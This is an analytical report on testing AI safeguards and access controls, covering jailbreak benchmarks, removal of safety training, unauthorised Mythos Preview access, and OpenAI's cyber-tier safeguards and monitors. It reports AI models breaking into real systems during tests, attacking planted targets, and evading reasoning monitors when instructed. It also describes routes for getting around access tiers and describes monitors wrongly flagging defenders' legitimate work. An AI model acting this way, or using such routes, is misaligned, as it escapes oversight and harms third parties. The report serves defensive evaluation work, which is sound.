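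A person who wants to build a weapon has no reason to leave a model's protections in place, so testers who want to know what that person could do have to remove the safety training themselves and measure what the model can still do. FAR.AI has released software for this, described in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. In its tests of Meta's Llama 3 models, removal increased compliance with harmful requests more in the larger models. Removal may also damage a model. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes the results as uncertain for the largest models, so testers should measure the remaining ability rather than assume it is intact.

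FAR.AI's own method shows how easily a determined user can get around safeguards on closed models. Its researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests and the sample answers for grading. An attacker could also use a jailbroken open-weight model instead of paying $58 or $14,200 to break a closed one. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, even perfect safeguards on a closed model mainly delay access to its dangerous abilities until an open-weight model catches up.

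### Training to the test, new attacks and the testers' customers

A public ranking gives developers a reason to train their safeguards on the attacks it uses, and FAR.AI made this easier by giving the companies an unredacted report before publication. FAR.AI regards such training as partly desirable because blocking common attacks removes a real danger. It can also draw 1,000 new combinations of its 67 techniques for each edition, so blocking only the old combinations would achieve little. But a developer could train against all 67 techniques and get a perfect result without getting better at stopping any others.

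Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through its competitions. The best check for either group would be to compare how well a model resists old attacks with how well it resists attacks invented after its release. A large gap would suggest that the developer had trained to the test.

Tests built from known attacks may also misrepresent how models compare. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competitions, Zou argued that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security. A Cisco study of 15 closed models supports him. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than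 single messages, so the ranking changed as well. FAR.AI's follow-up messages are fixed in advance and would miss much of this. FAR.AI responds that it set out to test a minimum. A cheap test of every model can identify the weak ones, so expensive experts can concentrate on those that pass.

Both groups also work for the companies they rank, which could tempt them to flatter customers or frighten other companies into becoming customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, acknowledge in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Gray Swan sells private red-teaming and says in its funding announcement that 11 recent system cards cite its work, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It also offers safety training to developers of open-weight models, which did worst on its prompt-injection benchmark.

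Gray Swan replies that it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Its results don't show obvious favouritism, since Nvidia helped to develop most of the benchmarks and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection. But the day after the launch, Gray Swan added results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests it now also ranks its own work. Because the test items are private, outsiders can't repeat the measurements. A government institute with no products to sell could rerun a random sample of the tests and publish whether it gets the same rates.

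## The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview and the testing of access controls

As well as using classifiers to limit what users can get out of a model, a developer can limit who uses it. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to around 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

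### What Anthropic confirmed and what the press reported

Anthropic has confirmed little about the case. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

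The other details come from the press, most of them from one unnamed person whose account Bloomberg checked against screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes passages in which this person describes a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that member's access with common internet research tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the contractor as a firm that does evaluation work. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

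The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group asked only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Outsiders can't check this without the usage logs. None of the reports claims that the group copied the model's weights.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this view: if 5,000 people each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. But the unauthorised users reportedly got in through a contractor, so a count of the approved companies' staff would have missed the people involved. Lindner also said, without giving evidence,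 that China must already have gained access.

By early December, Anthropic did not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the size of the group, exactly how it gained access and the date it lost access remain unverified.

### A grid of forbidden combinations

To test access controls, a tester lists the roles people can have, the assets that need protection and the actions someone might take. The tester then works out which combinations the rules allow and tries all the others.

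The grid below is for an invented developer. It has six roles, five assets and four actions (finding an asset, using it, changing it and granting someone else access to it), which makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. The table lists the 29 permitted combinations, and attempts at the other 91 should fail.

| Role | Public model | Restricted model | Model weights | Usage logs | Account permissions |
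|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Find, use, change | Find, use, change | Find, use | Find | Find |
| Administrator | Find, use, grant | Find, grant | Find | Find, use | Find, use, change |
| Approved partner | Find, use | Find, use | – | – | – |
| Contractor | Find, use | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluator whose contract has ended | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary customer | Find, use | – | – | – | – |

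The tester creates an account for each role and uses harmless copies of the assets. The tester also needs to test the 29 permitted combinations, since a system that refused everybody would otherwise pass. Some cells have conditions, such as a second person's approval before a researcher can use the weights, and the tester should try those cells without meeting the condition.

A script can try all 91 forbidden combinations in minutes, so testing only a sample saves little time. If one of the combinations works by mistake, a random sample of 30 has only a 33% chance of including it.

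In the April case, the important cells in the grid are those for a contractor who finds and uses the restricted model. The tester should give the contractor's account the model's correct address and confirm that the service still refuses access, because a guessable address does not protect the model. This test would have exposed the problem if the contractor's account had no right to use Mythos Preview. But the contractor may have had permission to evaluate the model and then let friends use it. It is unclear from the reports which of these happened, and the grid would not detect a shared login because the service cannot distinguish it from the contractor's own.

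### Contractors, expired accounts and inherited permissions

Testers who work from the developer's list of accounts can miss contractors' accounts, which may exist only in the contractor's own systems. Testing those accounts also requires the contractor's permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the April access to this gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's. The developer should repeat the grid everywhere the model runs. If the model runs in five places (the developer's own service, three clouds and one vendor), the 120 cells become 600.

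An expired account should be denied access in all 20 of its cells. If it still works, nobody complains, because the owner has left and may not know. Lists of active accounts may also omit it. The tester should ask for a list of every account the developer closed in the past year and try each one.

An account inherits permissions from the groups and projects it belongs to. Suppose a contractor joins a "model testing" group to evaluate a public model, and an administrator later gives that group access to a restricted one. The contractor can now use the restricted model although nobody has changed his account. A new test account with only the contractor role would be refused access, so the tester has to use copies of real accounts with all their memberships. The tester should also combine roles, because some pairs may let one person both request access and approve it. Six roles form 15 pairs,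 which adds 300 cells.

Some evidence suggests that these faults are common. The Bank of England keeps finding excessive access rights in its tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a case in which another company under contract to Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone.

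### Identity checks and the speed of revocation

An identity check links an account to a person. Testers can apply with a false employer or borrowed documents and count how many applications succeed. They can also test for account sharing by having two people in different cities use one login.

An access check may work well and still not collect the information a developer later needs. The US export ban of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not verify nationality at scale. A tester could ask a developer to suspend only the users from one country or employer,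 then count how many it wrongly suspends or misses. OpenAI's tiers of trusted users also depend on this kind of information about users.

The ban was also an unplanned test of Anthropic's ability to revoke access. TechSpot says the company had 90 minutes' notice. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, it disabled access within hours, but some American partners in Project Glasswing, which had grown to about 200 organisations by late May, kept their preview access. Neither report gives the time of the last successful request from a blocked user, which a test should measure.

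To measure how long a cut-off takes to end all access, testers keep sessions running on every product and in every cloud while someone orders the cut-off without warning. Blocking a password may not be enough, because many services give a signed-in user or program a digital token that works without it. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which thieves stole such tokens from a chatbot provider and used them to take data from its customers' Salesforce systems. If a token lasts 24 hours and the service checks permissions only when it issues one, a user who renewed just before the cut-off keeps access for almost a day. The average over all users would be 12 hours, but the developer should report the longest time, because an intruder can choose when to renew.

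### Logging and detection

Monitoring that looks only for harmful requests would not detect an intruder who uses the model for harmless work, such as building websites. More simply, the developer can compare the accounts that used the restricted model each day with the list of approved users. The developer can test this check by adding a few unapproved test accounts, having them send ordinary requests and measuring how long it takes for the first alarm to go off. Testers can also send a known number of requests through every product and check that each one appears in the logs under the right account.

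If Bloomberg's source is right, the group used Mythos Preview for 14 days before Bloomberg published its story. The group would have had about a 4% chance of going unnoticed for that long if the chance of detection had been an independent 20% each day. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorised access, so it is unclear whether the company's own monitoring had raised an alarm.

Later disclosures from Anthropic about a different failure give more detail on how it searches its records. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but an environment built by the testing company Irregular had a route to the internet. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test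 runs, and that in July it found three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this review was incomplete because it relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff preparing material for METR found the set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The larger scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

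Finding four known incidents is weak evidence that the scan would find an unknown one. Even if the four had been a random sample, finding all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a scan that misses up to 53% of incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan. Planting 100 varied, invented incidents among the transcripts would be a much better test, since finding all of them would lower that limit to about 3%. All these figures were reported by Anthropic, which said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

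Some customers don't want the developer to keep any transcripts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for them that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A developer that keeps no prompts or answers can't search them later for misuse the monitoring missed, so the monitoring has to catch it the first time. Testers can measure how well it does this by sending planted requests and keeping their own record of them.

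### Why outside evaluators need deep access

Outside evaluators check a developer's claims about a model, and some of the most useful checks require access that would also help an attacker. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who can only prompt the public version may underestimate a model, because its safeguards hide what it can do. A version without refusals gives a better estimate of dangerous abilities, but a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's login, could use it for a cyberattack. Access to the model's internal calculations makes the tests more accurate still, but also makes it easier to work out how the developer built the model.

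Giving testers more time similarly allows better testing but keeps their accounts open longer. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which left little time to design new tests or repeat doubtful ones.

Hurel and colleagues write that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without adequate restrictions, and that the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

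Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access. The risks and controls in the table come mostly from the RUSI report, but assigning them to levels involves some judgement.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it is suitable | Main added risk | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, basic documents | Minor updates and models with low risk | Misuse or copying through a stolen login | Hardware security keys, request limits, accounts that expire automatically |
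| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each token, and detailed documents | Models with significantly greater abilities | Working out the model's design | Interfaces limited to the agreed tests, review of queries, logs of every session |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, internal calculations and full documents | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result | Theft of the weights, or tampering with them | Secure hardware that allows no export, staff screening, supervised rooms on site |

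The names for levels of access are not yet precise enough for a contract. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning (training a model further) in white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues place it at AL2. Someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its safety training, so a developer that agrees to "AL2 access" should state whether this includes fine-tuning.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of the risk. For example, an evaluator could study some of a model's internal calculations through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. They acknowledge that the tools for this are still slow on large models and hard to use. Some secure enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at once.

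### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to each of eight security problems. They drew on published research, known incidents and three workshops, and consulted 39 experts in all.

| Access given | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreak | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Access left open |
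|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
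| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A High rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. It does not measure how likely or damaging the attack would be. This matters for a model like Mythos Preview, whose main danger comes from people using it. The forum's members needed only to send prompts and receive answers, and the matrix rates stolen logins and lingering access as Medium for that.

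Hurel and colleagues write that lingering access increases the danger for every type of access, but they don't rate that danger for people who can read a model's internals. It would be a serious problem if an evaluator could still read the weights a month after the contract ended. They describe the ratings as indicative and want evidence from real incidents to replace expert judgement over time. Google funded the project, and the participants included developers, who may prefer tight restrictions, and evaluators such as Irregular's Omer Nevo, who need access for their work. The study excludes evaluations by government regulators.

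The matrix is most useful for deciding what to test. If an evaluator can change a model's internals, the tester should check whether the altered copy can reach other users. For a stolen login, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware keys, minimal permissions and a check of the evaluator's security before work begins. For lingering access, they recommend automatic expiry, a checklist for the end of each contract and searches for dormant accounts. A developer can test all of these after a real evaluation by trying every login the day after the contract ends, attempting to copy out a marked file, and comparing its logs with the evaluator's notes.

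The Irregular incidents show that the evaluator's network needs testing as well. Even a developer that controls its own accounts perfectly may depend on a partner to isolate the model. Hamit reports that Anthropic promised stricter checks of its partners' infrastructure.

### Distillation through permitted queries

In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries for distillation, training its own models on the answers. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek had abused a service it could legitimately use, not that it had broken in.

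Distillation passes every test in the grid because a customer has permission to send each query. The developer objects to the number of queries and their purpose, so a test for distillation has to cover many requests and often many accounts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that making a useful copy of a model requires 10 million answers and the developer limits each account to 10,000 a day. One account would need 1,000 days, but 100 accounts would finish in 10. If the developer closes each account after five days, the attacker needs 200 accounts. At $50 to get each one past the identity check, this costs $10,000, which would hardly deter a company. At $1,000 each, it costs $200,000. Protection improves much more than it does from raising the price per account if the developer can tell that the accounts belong together and close them all at once.

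A red team can test this by opening accounts with different names and payment methods, spreading its queries across them and counting the answers it collects before the developer closes the last account. It should then train a small model on those answers and measure how much ability that model has copied, since the 10 million in the example could be far too high or too low for a real model.

The test should include honest customers who use the model heavily, to measure how many of them the developer blocks by mistake. Evaluators are especially likely to trigger an alarm because, like copiers, they send thousands of systematic questions. Hurel and colleagues suggest reviewing evaluators' query patterns and forbidding them by contract to record answers for distillation. Giving evaluators a higher limit that ends with their contract would be safer than exempting them from monitoring. An exemption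 would avoid false alarms, but it would let a copier with a stolen evaluator account collect answers freely.

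## OpenAI's safeguards at its High and Critical cyber levels

OpenAI vets users as one of several safeguards tied to the capability tiers in its Preparedness Framework. Its models reached both cyber tiers in 2026. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February, as High, and on 1 September it classified its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

### What the two levels require

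OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as having High cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It could do so by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and the writing of exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model's capability as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

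A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI says they must cover both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the measures are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

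At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, argues that the company committed to very little because it specified no level of assurance. The commentary also says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

That edition, the second, still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would revise the framework, but no new edition seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI has changed its practice instead. In November it described safety cases, a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or release, and a rule that frontier models train without live internet access. OpenAI can change these practices without changing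 the framework, so a tester needs to know which of them it regards as binding.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary label

OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model had reached its High cyber level, though it had no definitive evidence of this. It used three sets of tests as warning signs: hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three, and it completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because real networks have more defences and distractions than the simulated ones.

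OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier identified conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model, the safety reasoner, determined whether they were dangerous. OpenAI also tracked repeated misuse by each account and sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Anyone with a login could use the model's advanced abilities by default, and only people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity.

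Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the safety reasoner in two campaigns. In one, which took 1,375 hours, they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. In the other, they found 132 harmful examples that the reasoner should have blocked. The reasoner was attached to earlier models at the time, so neither campaign tested the exact combination that OpenAI released. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks did not need to delay the launch, because other safeguards remained and it would fix the gaps.

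AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. On 77.8% of the prohibited requests, the jailbreak succeeded at least once in 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent and every request equally hard, the success rate per attempt would be 0.75%. An attacker would therefore fail many times, which would give account monitoring a good chance of detecting the attack. OpenAI cited this monitoring as a reason to accept the remaining risk, but it reported no test of how many attempts an account can make before losing access. It could have measured this by running AISI's jailbreak from an ordinary account.

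Precaution makes sense here, since adding safeguards too late can do more damage than adding them too early, but it makes the label less informative. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of the challenges in its benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI also treated as High, solved six of ten. Because the tier covers models with very different abilities, readers can learn little from a passed safeguard test at High unless the developer also states how capable the model was.

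Public statements can also easily omit this uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI was clearer about Astra. It first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and later that the model met the threshold.

### The August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release.

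Meanwhile, evaluations of Astra produced unexpectedly strong results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The next day, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It had previously required monitoring for tool use in reinforcement learning and evaluations, but not for all other internal use.

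On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not meet the new isolation standard. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will enforce a control even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI says monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The sequence of events also exposes a weakness in the framework. OpenAI promises safeguards while it develops a Critical model, but it can only measure a model's ability after training some version of it, and testing that version is already a form of internal use.

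A developer can reduce this problem by applying the next tier's safeguards to any model it expects to be much stronger than the last, and relaxing them if the tests go well. OpenAI has moved towards this with Astra-based models, which must pass alignment tests before internal use and are then restricted for a period. An auditor could measure the gap in August by listing every run before 7 August in which Astra had tools and counting those without a monitor.

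The rule for High models is weaker. In February OpenAI wrote that people could read its framework as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. In the same document it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this, so it could not reliably tell which High models the requirement covered.

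### The launch of Astra compared with that of GPT-5.3-Codex

The table draws on OpenAI's own accounts of the two launches.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High | GPT-6 Astra, named Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the tier | OpenAI could not rule High out | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system |
| Safeguards against misuse | Refusal training, two-stage monitor, account tracking | Stronger versions of these, detectors that read the model's internal activity, stricter refusals for risky accounts |
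| Safeguards against the model's own actions | Monitoring of internal coding work that could detect harm but not prevent it | Alignment tests before internal use; monitors that can stop a task, both inside OpenAI and for customers |
| Outside jailbreak testing | 3,526 hours by expert red-teamers, six complete universal jailbreaks; AISI found another in about 10 hours | Four private organisations, hours not given; no jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria; no government tester named |
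| Protection of the weights | Access controls, egress limits, monitoring | Also encrypted checkpoints and stronger isolation |
| Advanced cyber work at launch | Open by default to anyone with a login | Open to a small group of testers |

To decide whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI's experts gave it a goal, source code and standard tools, but no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's own tests, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. The definition of Critical depends on how well defended the targets are, so OpenAI and Irregular would have to agree on what counts as hardened before anyone could say whether their results conflict.

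OpenAI improved the way it grades jailbreaks. In February, a jailbreak counted as successful if it produced prohibited answers to a handful of requests. For Astra, it also had to leave the model able to write exploits in a benchmark, which is closer to what an attacker needs. The four outside organisations could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Ordinary attackers can't, so the organisations' failure to find a successful jailbreak is stronger evidence for the safeguards than an ordinary attacker's failure would be. Still, if each organisation counts as one independent attempt, four failures can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 53% of such teams would find one.

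OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The search had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, and one part of it used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place for what it found. The search is a useful check on the outside teams' result because it shows that there were jailbreaks for them to find.

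The tests of Astra's own behaviour are more ambiguous, because it seems less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do something harmful but harder to catch if it does. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system, outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. However, Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when researchers instructed it to.

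For some API requests, OpenAI's misalignment monitor cannot link one request to the next or pause the work automatically, so a tester should plant the same harmless violation in every product and record whether it triggers an alarm and whether the task stops. Inside the company, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The planted violation would also show whether OpenAI meets these times.

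The public evidence about weight theft improved much less. The security passage in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card refers to the weights of ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product, so OpenAI probably copied it from an earlier document. For Astra, the company describes new encryption and continuous automated tests of its network boundaries. For both models, it neither reported the result of a red team's attempt to steal the weights nor said which class of attacker its defences should stop.

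### Access for vetted security professionals

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber together with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to SQ Magazine, individuals get access by verifying their identity, companies request it through a sales representative, and researchers doing the most sensitive work join by invitation. The programme, now also known as Daybreak, has since developed into several tiers.

| Tier | Who gets it | What it allows | Main conditions |
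|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General use and much defensive work | Monitoring; stricter refusals if the account looks risky |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and verified individuals | Confirming that a flaw is exploitable; some authorised attack testing | Vetting, monitoring and, for individual members, Advanced Account Security |
| Daybreak Red | Customers approved for advanced authorised work | Penetration testing and exploit development, with GPT-5.6 Cyber | Further approval |
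| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers at first | The same kind of work with a Critical model | Selection by OpenAI |

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of tasks that required a small exploit to prove that a flaw was real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised attack testing, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests without such limits.

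GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that the model helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers the same day, and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all of them over the following weeks. An attacker who gets into the top tier would therefore gain far more than a standard user who gets into Daybreak Blue without approval.

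### Testing the boundaries between tiers

Testers can use the same grid of forbidden combinations here as for other access controls, with one row for each tier. Because the tiers partly share a model, testers can't tell from a successful login which limits are switched on, and have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

Five harmless tasks would usually be enough to distinguish standard access from Daybreak Blue. For each task, the tester could ask Astra to write a small exploit against a practice program, then conclude that Daybreak Blue is active if Astra completes at least three. With standard access and a completion rate of 2.4%, Astra would complete three or more in only about one in 7,500 tests. With Daybreak Blue and a rate of 92%, it would complete fewer than three in about one in 220. The calculation assumes that success on one task doesn't affect the others, so the tasks should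 be varied.

With this method, testers can try the routes by which somebody might move up a tier:

- Turn off Advanced Account Security on a Daybreak Blue account. OpenAI's rule is that the user then gets standard access, and the tester should check this in sessions that were already open.
- Remove a member from an approved organisation's team and test the old login and any keys it created for programs.
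- Request GPT-6 Cyber by name from a Daybreak Blue account and from a Daybreak Red account that OpenAI has not selected.
- Apply again under a new identity after OpenAI has banned an account.
- Split a task reserved for Daybreak Red into small steps that each look acceptable, and spread them over several ordinary accounts.

Splitting a task is the hardest of these to stop, because every step stays within the rules. OpenAI described this danger in February as understudied and included it in its threat model for Astra. Testers should report how much of the whole task they completed and how long it took, compared with an approved user. If splitting the task makes it take ten times as long, the boundary is still useful because it slows attackers, even though it doesn't stop them.

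A stolen account also passes most of these checks. Advanced Account Security should make theft harder, but the tester still needs to measure how soon OpenAI notices a stolen account. A red team could do this by taking over a consenting customer's account and behaving differently from its owner. Approved users do legitimate work that resembles an attack, so intruders may be hardest to detect in the tiers where they could do the most harm.

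### The burden on defenders

Defenders object that such limits hurt them more than they hurt attackers. A company's security team obeys the terms of service and waits for approval, while a criminal can steal an account, look for a jailbreak or use an open-weight model. Defenders also need to write exploits, because an exploit is often the best way to prove that a flaw deserves urgent repair.

OpenAI concedes that, before Astra's release, it expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Its *Cyber Safety* page warns security professionals that its systems may mistake their work for misuse and send their requests to the older GPT-5.2. On a deliberately difficult set of examples in February, the safety reasoner caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged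 should have been flagged.

Even an accurate monitor would mostly interrupt honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose one security conversation in 1,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 11 honest conversations for each malicious one it caught.

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. It expects powerful cyber abilities to spread quickly in any case, so restrictions would help only for a limited time. The results for Daybreak Blue support this approach for approved users, because Daybreak Blue removes most of the restrictions on ordinary defensive work. It does not help a volunteer who maintains widely used software but lives in a country that OpenAI excludes or cannot pass the vetting.

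Researchers could test the complaint by giving the same flaw to a defender with standard access and to a red-teamer acting as a criminal, and timing how long each takes to confirm that the flaw is exploitable. The defender's time should include waiting for approval, and the red-teamer's should include finding a jailbreak or another model. If approval takes two weeks and the jailbreak takes 10 hours, as AISI's did in February, the limits have delayed the defender more than the attacker. For a model that resists jailbreaks as well as Astra appears to, the attacker could easily be the one delayed more.

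### Who decides that the safeguards are sufficient

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to "confirm internally and show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient. For both launches it wrote an internal Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group and published a summary. It reasonably left out details that could help attackers, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the omitted evidence supports the conclusion.

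The standard leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient in February with six complete universal jailbreaks on record, and again in September after outside teams had found none that met its criteria. Both decisions may have been right, because Astra is much more dangerous and needs stronger protection. But without a pass mark set in advance, nobody can tell whether one qualifying jailbreak would have stopped Astra's release or OpenAI would again have promised to fix it afterwards.

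OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in finding its safeguards good enough. But it has also shown it can decide against a release. By November it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such decisions, but it is part of the same organisation. An outside reviewer with access to the complete Safeguards Report could check the evidence without exposing it to attackers. The reviewer would still need OpenAI to state beforehand which results would block a launch.

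## The UK AI Security Institute's hardened network as a test with AI attackers

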